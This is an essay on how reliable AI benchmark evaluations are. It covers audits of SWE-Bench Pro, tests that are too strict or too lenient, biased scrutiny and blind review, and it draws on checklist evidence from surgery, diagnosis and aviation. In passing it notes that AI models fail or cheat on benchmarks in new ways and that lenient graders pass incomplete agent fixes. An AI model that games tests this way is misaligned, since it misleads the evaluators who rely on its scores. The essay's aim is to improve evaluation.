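Other reviewers have since covered all of SWE-Bench Pro. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, which built the benchmark, had 23 engineers spend 404 hours on it. The engineers rejected the automatic flags on 45 of 200 tasks and added missing requirements to the instructions of 119 tasks. Of these repairs, 94 came from a final review of the full benchmark rather than from a confirmed flag, so an audit limited to flagged tasks can miss many problems. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models apply a fixed rubric to every task, but the rubric covered only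 tests that require something the agent was never told.

| Review of SWE-Bench Pro | Tasks covered | Tasks judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 286 flagged | 200 (27% of 731) |
| OpenAI, five engineers per task | 286 flagged | 249 (34%) |
| Dan and colleagues | All 731 | 480 repaired or removed (66%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 | 258 (35%), overly strict tests only |

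The 66% includes 223 tasks in which only the grading files needed changes, for instance to stop a test program from running out of memory. Without those, Dan and colleagues' total is 257 tasks, or 35%. Three of the four reviews then fall between 34% and 35%, but the reviewers may have faulted different tasks. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its finding without the verdict on each task, so outsiders can't compare its verdicts with those of other reviews.

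### Two views of expert intuition

Psychologists who studied different kinds of experts reached very different conclusions about their intuition. In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult decisions. The commanders seldom compared options. They usually recognized a situation as a familiar type, which brought a suitable action to mind. They then imagined taking that action, and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making. Something similar probably happens when an evaluator sees the same import error in 20 transcripts and immediately suspects a missing package.

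In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions about people, such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend, with those of simple formulas that combined a few facts in a fixed way. In nearly all of about 20 studies, the formulas did at least as well as the experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined the results of 136 studies and found that mechanical methods, such as formulas, were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, mechanical methods were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and experts were clearly better in 6% to 16%.

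One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person can be swayed by a vivid detail or by fatigue. Meehl allowed for exceptions. A formula may predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Evaluators come across such cases too, as when the SLEEP command in CVE-Bench's logs turned out not to prove an attack. But people who are allowed to overrule a formula tend to see exceptions too often.

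Daniel Kahneman, who shared Meehl's doubts about experts, worked with Klein to find out why the two disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The same signs in the work must usually mean the same thing, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Fire commanders largely meet both conditions, while people who pick individual stocks or forecast distant political events meet neither. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can feel sure of a pattern that doesn't exist. Kahneman and Klein added that professionals may be skilled at only some parts of their job. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking accounts but much worse at recognizing signs of fraud.

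### Does AI evaluation meet the two conditions?

An evaluator's job seems to divide in the same way. Broken software offers regular cues and fast feedback. For example, an evaluator who suspects a missing package can install it, rerun the task and learn within minutes whether they were right. An experienced evaluator's hunches about such faults are therefore probably quite reliable.

Judging whether tests are fair also involves regular cues, though weaker ones. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* describes a program that writes down lessons from tasks people have already labeled and looks up the relevant ones when judging a new task. With GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised the F1 score for spotting inadequate tests in Python projects from 12.7% to 79.4%, so lessons from old tasks clearly help with new ones. In seven other programming languages, the score rose only from 20.3% to 40.0%. The program also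 learned to predict people's verdicts, which may have included their shared mistakes.

People agree more when the question is specific. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) describes an audit of a data engineering benchmark in which reviewers decided whether the agent or the benchmark caused each wrong column in a table. On a sample of 50 columns, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.851 out of 1. It fell to 0.755 when they had to choose among 14 categories of error. The SWE-bench developers and the graders who labeled transcripts for Mohl and colleagues' scanners disagreed more. For the developers, this is probably because they had to imagine every reasonable fix and decide whether the tests would accept it, whereas a reviewer can trace a wrong column.

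Feedback on such judgments is slow. The 2024 developers received feedback during their training, but the faults they later missed were found 18 months after the benchmark's release, when OpenAI asked other engineers to check it. Few of the developers probably learned much from that.

Judgments about what a model could do with better prompts or tools come closest to failing both conditions. Evaluators often never find out whether they were right, because developers replace the model before anyone has tried the necessary fixes. METR made this kind of judgment when it concluded that most of an o1 checkpoint's failures were "likely spurious". Cues such as the wording of refusals also change, and a habit that indicates a problem in one scaffold may be normal in another. New models arrive every few months, so an evaluator has little time to learn one model's quirks before they stop mattering.

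New models can provide a different kind of feedback by exposing old mistakes about tasks. Dan and colleagues ran four agent setups on SWE-Bench Pro and looked for reasonable solutions that the tests had rejected. This flagged 39 tasks that an earlier comparison of the instructions with the tests had missed. Evaluators' knowledge of how tasks go wrong may therefore improve over time, even as their knowledge of particular models goes out of date.

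Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions came true because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them. An evaluator who discards failed tasks that seem broken can be misled in a similar way, because removing failures raises the score whether or not the tasks were broken.

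### Uneven scrutiny

People tend to check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. In a 1992 experiment, Peter Ditto and David Lopez had students test their saliva for a made-up enzyme condition. Students who believed the result was bad took longer to accept it and were more likely to repeat the test than those who believed the same result was good. Similarly, an evaluator may look for bugs after a disappointing score but publish a pleasing one immediately.

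Reviews of AI benchmarks often check failures more closely than successes, as METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did. OpenAI's February audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, Brand and Denain read only tasks that no leading agent had solved, and *ELT-Bench-Verified* covers only one agent's failures. There are innocent reasons for this, since failures are a natural place to look when scores stop rising, and reading everything takes a lot of time. But such reviews miss tests that are too lenient, so every correction raises the score.

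People who examined passing solutions found errors in the other direction. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the projects' maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so this doesn't mean half the passes were wrong. Zhang and colleagues removed one block of changes at a time from the reference fixes in DeepSWE, the benchmark that had replaced SWE-Bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's index. The official graders still gave full marks to an incomplete fix on 36 of 106 tasks, though some of the missing blocks may not have mattered.

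What the tests check can change a score a lot. Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the SWE-bench Verified tests they considered too strict, then regraded failed attempts by the top 30 agents on the public leaderboard. Based on their figures, the average agent in this group had originally passed about 373 of the 500 tasks. If every attempt that now passed counted as a success, the median agent would gain 45 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu also cite SWE-ABS, a project that added stricter tests and rejected about 20% of the previously passing fixes from a top-30 group of agents.

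| Correction | Approximate score |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Loosen strict tests only | 84% |
| Tighten lenient tests only | 60% |
| Both | 69% |

These numbers are rough because Aggarwal and Hu regard their gain as an upper bound, the two lists of agents may differ, and the stricter tests may have rejected some good fixes. Even so, a careful evaluator who made only the first correction would raise the score by nine points when it should perhaps have fallen by six.

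It is harder to show that evaluators' hopes influence where they look. OpenAI had a reason to welcome bad news about SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, had scored just 31 points on it, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But Scale AI's later repairs suggest that OpenAI's criticism was largely right, whatever its motives. None of these audits ran a direct test, which would give evaluators identical transcripts, tell half of them that the score was good news and half that it was bad, and measure how hard each group looked for faults. There is strong evidence that scrutiny is often uneven, but the evidence that wishful thinking causes this in AI evaluation is mostly circumstantial.

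### Blind review and checks fixed in advance

In a blind review, the reviewer doesn't know which verdict would be convenient or what an earlier reviewer decided. The best evidence that blinding helps comes from medicine. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2012) collected 21 clinical trials that had used both blinded and unblinded assessors. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment effect, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. The outcomes were mostly subjective, so they are a fair comparison for a judgment about why an agent failed.

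Some AI evaluators have started to use blind review. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit in which language models first labeled the tasks of a security benchmark in two rounds. Two people who had not seen the labels then independently reviewed each of 90 tasks on which the rounds had agreed. Two of the labels were wrong. Unlike the sample in OpenAI's July audit, this one included 40 tasks that the models had judged clean. The reviewers found no errors in the labels of those 40, but the number is small enough that the error rate for tasks judged clean could still be as high as about 7.5%.

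Dan and colleagues used a blind test to check their repairs. After one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, tried to solve the task from the new instructions. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is better than asking a colleague whether the instructions look clear, because someone who already knows the answer can easily overlook what the instructions leave out.

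Neither project compared blind with ordinary review, so nobody can say how much blinding improved the results. Removing a transcript's recorded verdict is easy, and Cursor's auditing agent worked without seeing it, but hiding the model's identity is harder because a reviewer may recognize its style or typical refusals.

The other remedy is to decide what to check before seeing the results. Aggarwal and Hu required in advance that their two models flag at least 70% of tasks known to have overly strict tests and at most 15% of tasks known to be fine. After adjusting the rubric on 138 tasks, they froze it and applied it once to 206 others, where it flagged 89% of the faulty tasks and 4% of the sound ones. Even a one-paragraph version met both targets on the first set. Meehl would probably not have been surprised that a simple rule, applied consistently, did so well. But human experts had labeled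 the faulty tasks, and the test included only clear cases, so the result doesn't show that the rubric can replace experts on difficult ones.

Their control group was just as valuable. After the model loosened the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of the failed fixes passed. Loosening any test lets more fixes through, so this figure alone doesn't show that most of those fixes had been right all along. For comparison, Aggarwal and Hu also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes there passed. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the fixes that the researchers inspected solved the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way.

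An evaluator could apply the same discipline to an ordinary test by deciding beforehand which transcripts to read, which faults to look for, and how to correct the score, with the same rules for passes and failures. An evaluator who finds a new fault after seeing the score shouldn't ignore it, but can define it in writing, check every attempt for it, and publish the score with and without the correction. Ganhotra similarly argues that every leaderboard score should come with an "audit trail" that reports what reviewers checked, what they removed, and the score on any cleaner subset. If the audit trail also included the verdict on each task, readers could check whether the reviewers had looked only where it suited them.

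## What does the evidence from surgery and diagnosis show about checklists?

The developers of AI evaluation checklists haven't tested whether people find more faults when they use one. Medical researchers have been testing their own checklists for about 20 years, with conflicting results. In one famous study, deaths after surgery fell by almost half when hospitals introduced a checklist, but in a much larger study they hardly changed.

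Most medical checklists remind staff to carry out steps that everyone agrees on, such as giving an antibiotic before an operation. Checklists have a weaker record in diagnosis, which is closer to what an evaluator does when trying to explain a strange score.

### The WHO surgical checklist

In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the operating room. The team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, checks for allergies, makes sure any antibiotic was given within the last hour, and counts the needles and sponges. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role and discuss what might go wrong.

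Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) ran the first large test, reported in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*. They followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania, then introduced the checklist and followed another 3,955. The share of patients who died in the hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

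Staff also carried out more of the steps on the checklist. The share of patients who received all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%. Complications fell most at a hospital where only 30% of patients had been getting antibiotics at the right time. With the checklist, 96% did, and the complication rate fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. That hospital had only 9% of the patients in the study but accounted for about a third of the overall fall in complications. The study's overall result remained statistically significant without that hospital.

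Complications at another hospital fell from 11.6% to 7.0%, which is harder to explain because its staff had already been doing all six steps for 94% of patients, and the checklist didn't change that figure. The introductions and briefings may have helped, since none of the hospitals had held formal team briefings before, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams did either. Something unrelated to the checklist may also have changed.

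### Why before-and-after comparisons can mislead

Haynes and colleagues compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist. This design can't separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed at about the same time. Surgery may have been getting safer anyway. Staff may have done better because they knew they were being studied (the Hawthorne effect). The people recording complications may have changed how they recorded them. A hospital that starts a safety program after a few bad months will also tend to improve even if the program has no effect, because those months were probably due in part to chance.

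Haynes and colleagues answered some of these objections. Their study took less than a year, which is too short for an ordinary trend to cut deaths in half, and American surgical data showed no similar improvement in 2007. The mix of patients stayed about the same. The improvement didn't depend on whether a researcher was watching in the operating room, although staff at every site knew about the program either way. The researchers would have preferred to assign the checklist to operating rooms at random, but staff in the other rooms would soon have picked up the same habits.

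Programs to prevent catheter infections show how much a trend can matter. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan. They wanted doctors who put a catheter into a large vein to follow five procedures:

- wash their hands
- use full sterile coverings
- clean the skin with the disinfectant chlorhexidine
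- avoid the groin if possible
- remove catheters that the patient no longer needs

The average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

England then ran its own version, called Matching Michigan, in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011. The units joined in four groups at different times. The first group started with 3.7 infections per 1,000 days, and the final rate across the program was about 1.5, a 60% reduction. The program's own evaluation, *Matching Michigan*, concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend, which a simple before-and-after comparison would have missed. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explaining Matching Michigan* that units still waiting to join had been improving just as quickly. Infections that patients had picked up outside intensive care, which the program didn't target,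 also fell at the same rate.

Some evidence suggests that the Michigan result was more than a trend. Pronovost and colleagues found no similar fall outside the state, and Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a later randomized trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the program improved faster than the general trend. Also, the procedures as a package were new to many Michigan units, whereas they had been official policy in England since 2007. The program probably worked where practice was poor and added little where it was already good.

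### Ontario and Norway

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) used this as a natural experiment, comparing more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital introduced the checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be chance, and the complication rate stayed at almost 4%.

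Many of these patients had minor operations, and about 60% went home the same day. But the minor operations don't seem to explain why the checklist made so little difference, because patients who stayed in the hospital didn't clearly benefit either. Their risk of death was 1.71% before the checklist, slightly higher than in the WHO study, and 1.58% after it, a drop that could again have been due to chance.

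Complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three. At the usual threshold for significance, about five of the 101 hospitals would show a significant change by chance alone. Any of the six could have published its result as a success, and journals are more likely to print successes than failures. Urbach and colleagues avoided this bias by including nearly every hospital in the province.

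The Ontario study also used a before-and-after design, so an unnoticed change could have hidden a benefit. A stepped-wedge trial deals with this better. Every group eventually gets the checklist, but in a random order, so researchers can compare groups that have started with groups still waiting. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported such a trial with five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, where a new specialty started every three to four weeks.

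| Study | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Before and after, 8 hospitals | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Urbach and colleagues | Before and after, 101 hospitals | 0.71% to 0.65% | 3.86% to 3.82% |
| Haugen and colleagues | Stepped wedge, 2 hospitals | 1.6% to 1.0% | 19.9% to 11.5% |

The fall in deaths in Norway was not statistically significant. It came almost entirely from the smaller hospital, where the death rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. At the teaching hospital, it fell from 1.4% to 1.3%.

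The fall in complications is more convincing, but the trial was weaker than one that randomizes thousands of patients. Haugen and colleagues randomized only the order in which five specialties started using the checklist, so a change in one specialty could sway the result. Orthopedic operations, which lead to far fewer complications than heart surgery, made up 33% of the comparison group and 55% of the checklist group. After the researchers adjusted for specialty and other differences, the odds of a complication were still almost twice as high without the checklist.

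The 11.5% also leaves out 820 operations in which staff skipped some or all of the checklist. Including them raises the figure to 12.4%, which is still a large improvement. This is the fairer comparison, because staff don't always use a checklist their hospital has adopted.

Later reviews haven't settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, and its title summarizes its conclusion. One American study in that review found that wound infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections across all specialties fell only from 3.13% to 2.96%. If researchers look at enough specialties separately, one may improve by chance. Another review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, covers 13 studies published between 2009 and 2021, none of them randomized.

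### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that Ontario's hospitals had checklists but didn't use them properly. Reported use was at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but that figure came from the hospitals themselves. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where the checklist was mandatory but staff fully completed it in only 39% of operations. The odds of death there fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the checklist and didn't fall among the others.

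That comparison is unreliable because the patients with incomplete checklists may already have been sicker. A team is probably most likely to skip a checklist when a dying patient needs surgery urgently. Urbach and colleagues also thought this selection explained much of the difference. In the Norwegian trial, the published figures imply a complication rate of about 15% in the 820 operations with a skipped or partial checklist, compared with 11.5% in those with a full one, but the same selection could explain that gap.

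Weak data is another possible explanation. Ontario's figures for complications came from administrative records, which miss many complications, while Haynes and colleagues trained people to look for them. The Ontario records could therefore have missed a real improvement. But weak data can't explain the result for deaths, which hospitals count reliably.

Chance probably explains part of the difference between the WHO and Ontario results on deaths. The WHO study recorded only about 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 afterward, which is compatible with a reduction of roughly 17% to 65%. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction to a small increase. The two ranges barely overlap, so the true effect in ordinary hospitals is probably much smaller than the halving in the WHO study and may be zero.

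A third explanation is that the checklist itself isn't what makes surgery safer. *Reality check for checklists* (Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues, 2009) made this argument about the Michigan program, which newspapers had presented as a triumph for a simple list. The paper, co-written by program leader Peter Pronovost, called the program "a complex, cultural, and organisational change effort."

The details of the program support them. Each hospital chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work. Intensive care units set up carts with the necessary supplies, and staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step unless it was an emergency. Units received monthly reports of their infections. Before the program, only 19% of the hospitals included chlorhexidine in their catheter kits, so the organizers wrote to ask the hospitals' chief executives to stock it. A checklist item about chlorhexidine would have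 helped little if doctors didn't have any. Pronovost and colleagues didn't watch doctors insert catheters, so they couldn't say how often anyone used the checklist or which part of the program worked.

Bosk and colleagues weren't against checklists, but they worried about hospitals that hand one out and consider the problem solved. Penn Today's *Hospital Checklists Need a Reality Check, According to Penn Collaborative Study* recounts one of their examples, a 17-year-old girl who died in 2003 after receiving an organ of the wrong blood type, although the hospital had checklists for blood type. In a passage quoted by Running Hospital's *Checklists ain't all* (2010), they wrote that safer care requires simplifying what people have to do, measuring the results and reporting them back, and improving the culture.

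Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing English intensive care units. Of 17 units in the program, 11 changed little, five built on improvements they had already begun, and only one transformed its work. Staff at only eight of the 17 understood that they should use the checklist while inserting the catheter rather than fill it in afterward, and only two units consistently used it that way.

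In the unit that changed most, collecting data had revealed an infection rate that shocked the staff. A young senior doctor then had nurses watch each insertion and encouraged them to interrupt, even when he or another senior doctor was putting in the catheter. At another unit, a junior doctor described inserting catheters wearing only gloves because the senior doctor did it that way and wouldn't allow anything else, so giving the junior doctor a checklist wouldn't have changed much.

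The evidence that checklists work by changing culture is still mostly indirect. Urbach and colleagues note that, apart from the WHO study, the studies with large effects had combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of lists. But Haugen and colleagues surveyed Norwegian staff and didn't find the improvement in safety culture they had expected, even though complications fell. Staff did say they could handle complex situations better with the checklist. A trial that gave some hospitals only the checklist, some only the team training, and some both would help to separate their effects.

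### Known steps and unknown problems

Whatever caused the results in these studies, the checklists helped people do what they already knew they should do. Alexander Arriaga and colleagues (2013) tested this more directly by putting 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated emergencies. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. The teams missed 6% of the key steps with a checklist and 23% without one.

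This trial is stronger evidence than the WHO study in one way, because the researchers randomly chose when each team had the checklists. It shows that trained people forget steps under pressure and that a list helps them remember, but not how many lives the checklists would save, since no patients were at risk. Each checklist listed the steps for treating a particular crisis, such as a cardiac arrest or a severe allergic reaction, once the team had identified it. A team that mistook an allergic reaction for blood loss could therefore have followed every step of the wrong checklist.

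A BMJ viewpoint quoted in PPAHS's *Safety Checklists Hold Potential But Healthcare Industry Needs to Reexamine Fundamentals* (2016) draws a similar distinction. It recommends checklists for verifying procedures that follow a fixed sequence, and briefings for complex work in which people may have to adapt. The WHO checklist combines the two, but the viewpoint advises hospitals to keep them separate, because a team busy completing a list may not make the mental shift that a briefing requires.

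Diagnosis is mostly work of the second kind. The doctor doesn't know the answer and may not know which questions to ask. In *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*, John Ely, Mark Graber and Pat Croskerry (2011) proposed several kinds of checklist for diagnosis. A general checklist reminds doctors to slow down and reconsider, for instance by asking what else the problem could be. A differential diagnosis checklist names the possible causes of a symptom, such as chest pain, so that the doctor doesn't overlook one. They also suggested lists of common mistakes in diagnosing particular diseases. Others have since tested the idea.

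The second and third kinds give doctors knowledge, while a general reminder only asks them to use what they already know. A reminder to think again might lead a doctor to consider a torn aorta, but only if the doctor has learned that it can cause chest pain.

### Tests of diagnostic checklists

An experiment by Juliane Kämmer and colleagues (2021) shows both the value and the danger of listing possible causes. They had 90 advanced medical students diagnose six simulated patients on a computer. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, which included the right diagnosis for only half of the patients.

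| List of possible diagnoses | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Included the right diagnosis | 75% |
| Left out the right diagnosis | 43% |

The six-point drop with the incomplete list could easily be due to chance, but the 26-point gain is too large for that. A list containing the right diagnosis also helped more than a prompt to write down alternatives. Students spent about three minutes on a case without a list, just under four with a complete list, and more than four with a list that lacked the right diagnosis.

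These figures suggest how complete such a list has to be to improve accuracy. If it includes the right cause in a share *c* of cases, expected accuracy is 0.75*c* + 0.43(1 − *c*). When *c* is about 19%, this equals the 49% that students achieved without a list, and when *c* is 80%, it is about 69%. Even a very incomplete list might therefore be worth having, but people who rely on one for years may stop looking beyond it, and an experiment with six cases can't show whether they do.

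Studies of electrocardiograms, which are tracings of the heart's electrical activity, are less encouraging. In 2013, Matthew Sibbald and colleagues had 15 experts interpret 18 tracings. The experts made fewer errors when they checked their interpretation against a checklist than when they checked it without one, even though a checklist might be expected to get in an expert's way. But in 2019, Sibbald and different colleagues compared a checklist of knowledge about the tracings, a checklist about biases in thinking, and no checklist. They tested 40 new doctors and 21 cardiology trainees, who had more experience. Neither checklist produced significantly better results, even though the researchers had designed half of the cases to push people toward a wrong answer, which a checklist about bias should help prevent.

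The two studies' results may conflict because the experts in 2013 used the checklist to verify an interpretation they had already made, while the doctors in 2019 used theirs while interpreting. Both experiments were also small, so chance alone may explain the conflict. In another of Sibbald's experiments, doctors in training examined a simulator that produces heart sounds. Checking their diagnosis against a checklist helped only if they could go back and examine the simulator again for anything they had missed.

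Jawad Al-Khafaji and colleagues (2022) systematically reviewed 25 diagnostic checklists. Of the 14 whose effect on diagnosis had been measured, seven improved it, six didn't, and one had mixed results. Checklists about concrete tasks did better than those about the doctor's thinking, reducing errors in five of seven studies compared with four of ten. Those numbers are too small to prove a difference, but Kämmer's experiment points the same way. It seems better to give people something specific to check than to tell them to think harder.

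### What carries over to AI evaluation

The evidence from surgery applies best to steps that evaluators know about but often skip, such as running an agent that does nothing. This test takes little effort and exposed a serious fault in τ-Bench, but only one of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had reported the score of any trivial agent. This resembles the hospital where most patients weren't getting antibiotics on time, so a checklist could plausibly make a large difference. A team that already runs such tests on every benchmark would probably benefit much less, as in the English units where the recommended procedures were already routine.

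Ontario's experience is a warning about requiring people to report that they have used a checklist. Hospitals there reported nearly perfect compliance, but patients were hardly any safer. Evaluators could also publish a completed checklist for a faulty benchmark. τ-Bench received full marks for task validity although half of its airline tasks had faults. Publishing what each check found would be more useful. Readers would learn much more from "The do-nothing agent scored 38%" than from a tick beside "we ran a do-nothing agent."

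The English program also suggests that it matters who is allowed to act on a failed check. In the unit that improved most, a nurse could stop a senior doctor. The equivalent in AI evaluation would be a junior evaluator who could delay publishing a score after finding a problem, even if the developer was waiting for it. This is only an analogy, but a checklist is of little use if nobody is allowed to stop the work when an item fails.

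Finding the cause of a strange score is closer to diagnosis. An evaluator could use a list of possible causes, including missing software, a strict grader, leaked answers and refusals, much as Kämmer's students used their list of diagnoses. Her results suggest that such a list would help when it contains the real cause and do little when it doesn't. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for instance, wouldn't lead anyone to suspect refusals. Sibbald's simulator experiment suggests giving evaluators access to the environment as well as the transcripts, so they can rerun a task to test an idea from the list.

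The evaluator's job is harder than the doctor's in two ways. The causes of chest pain change very slowly, so a good list of them stays good for decades, but AI models change every few months and fail or cheat in new ways, so a list of causes covers a smaller share of cases as it gets older. Patients also usually see a doctor because they feel ill, and the students in Kämmer's experiment knew from the start that something was wrong and what the main complaint was. A spurious score can look normal, as the UK AI Security Institute's scores did, and a list of possible causes doesn't help an evaluator who sees no reason to consult it.

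AI evaluation also has no outcome as clear as death. Surgical researchers can compare death rates even if they disagree about other things, because using a checklist doesn't change what counts as a death. Evaluators would like to measure how far a published score is from the model's true ability, but they usually don't know the true ability. Counting the faults that people find is a poor substitute, because a checklist may raise the count either by making people look harder or by making them call harmless oddities faults.

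Even in surgery, complications are much harder to compare than deaths. Haugen and colleagues counted minor complications and urinary infections, while Haynes and colleagues counted only major complications and excluded urinary infections. This is probably one reason the complication rate in Norway was still higher with the checklist than the WHO study's rate without it. Definitions matter at least as much for faults in a benchmark. OpenAI reviewed the same 286 SWE-Bench Pro tasks twice and found 200 broken tasks in one review and 249 in the other, a difference large enough to hide the effect of a fairly good checklist.

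A trial of checklists for evaluators could give everyone the same transcripts from benchmarks with known faults, so it wouldn't have to adjust for one group having harder cases. Surgical trials can't do this because surgeons can't operate on the same patient twice. By giving students the same cases, Kämmer and colleagues detected a large effect with only 90 students and six cases, while researchers can still dispute whether the checklist had any effect in the much larger hospital studies.

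## What does the evidence from aviation show about checklists?

People who promote checklists in other fields often point to airlines, which have used them for decades and have few accidents. But US law requires airlines to use checklists, so researchers can't compare ordinary flights with and without them, as they did with surgery. Most of the evidence comes from watching crews and investigating crashes. It shows in unusual detail how checklists fail, but it is a poor guide to how many lives they save.

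### The crash of the Model 299

On October 30, 1935, Boeing's Model 299, the prototype of a large four-engine bomber, took off from Wright Field in Ohio with the controls for its tail surfaces locked. It pitched up, stalled and crashed. The Army pilot, Ployer Hill, and Boeing's test pilot, Leslie Tower, died of their injuries.

Schamel's *How the Pilot's Checklist Came About* gives the popular version of what followed. Newspapers called the plane too much for one man to fly, so its pilots wrote checklists for takeoff, flight, before landing and after landing. Twelve of the bombers then flew 1.8 million miles without a serious accident.

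The locked controls are well documented. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Model 299 Crash* (1935) gives the investigating board's three possible explanations: nobody had tried to release the lock, the pilot had pressed the handle only partway, or the mechanism had malfunctioned. The board's findings don't mention a checklist. According to Samuel's *30 Oct 1935*, the copilot, Donald Putt, later recalled that neither he nor Hill had unlocked the controls.

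The rest of the story is less certain. Schamel names no newspaper and lists only popular books as references. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Checklist* (2013) agrees with Schamel that four checklists followed the crash but differs on who was aboard. It also describes earlier documents that came close to a checklist, including a British squadron's 1918 guide to the Bristol Fighter.

The 1.8 million miles are weak evidence that the checklists worked. Schamel also credits careful planning and rigorous training, and commanders had warned the crews that another accident would end the bomber program. That warning would probably have made any crew fly more carefully.

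### Normal and non-normal checklists

The first close study of how pilots use checklists came more than 50 years later. Between 1987 and 1989, three American airliners crashed, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) blamed each crash partly on misused checklists. Degani and Wiener searched for research on checklist design and found none. They watched 42 crews on 72 flights at one airline, interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines, and read accident and incident reports. Their 1993 paper, *Cockpit Checklists*, is based on their longer NASA report of 1990.

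The study covered normal checklists, which crews use on every flight to confirm that they have set up the aircraft correctly. The pilots first set the controls from memory. Then one pilot reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and states its position. A mistake in the setup therefore goes unnoticed only if both pilots miss it during this second check.

A non-normal checklist tells the crew how to respond to a particular fault, such as an engine fire. Pilots rarely need these lists, so they usually read each step and then do it, but they memorize the first steps for the most urgent emergencies. For an AI evaluator, submitting the reference solutions before a test is like an item on a normal checklist. A procedure for repairing a grader that rejects correct answers would be a non-normal checklist, and it would help only after someone had identified the grader as the problem.

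Degani and Wiener saw crews weaken both safeguards. Some pilots gave the right answer as soon as they heard the item, without checking the control. Others recited the list from memory, and a few touched the card without picking it up. When a list was long, crews tended to set the controls while reading it, so nobody checked the settings afterward.

They advised keeping checklists short, putting the most critical items first, and having pilots state what they see, such as an altimeter reading, instead of saying "checked." They also recommended repeating a few "killer items," whose omission alone can cause a crash, and admitted that this conflicts with keeping the list short. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist weights its items equally, so a hurried evaluator can't use the weights to decide what to check first.

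### What an observer saw on 60 flights

*Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports how often crews departed from their procedures on 60 flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the cockpit and recorded every deviation he could see, however small. In the table below, "monitoring" means keeping track of the aircraft and the other pilot's actions.

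| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Crews averaged 15 deviations per flight, but a flight has so many steps that Dismukes and Berman put the error rate at probably well under 1%. On the 31 flights whose outcomes they analyzed, 89% of the deviations had no visible effect beyond weakening a safeguard. The 18% catch rate therefore doesn't measure how often crews catch dangerous errors. Berman also observed alone, so nobody could check how consistently he recorded what he saw.

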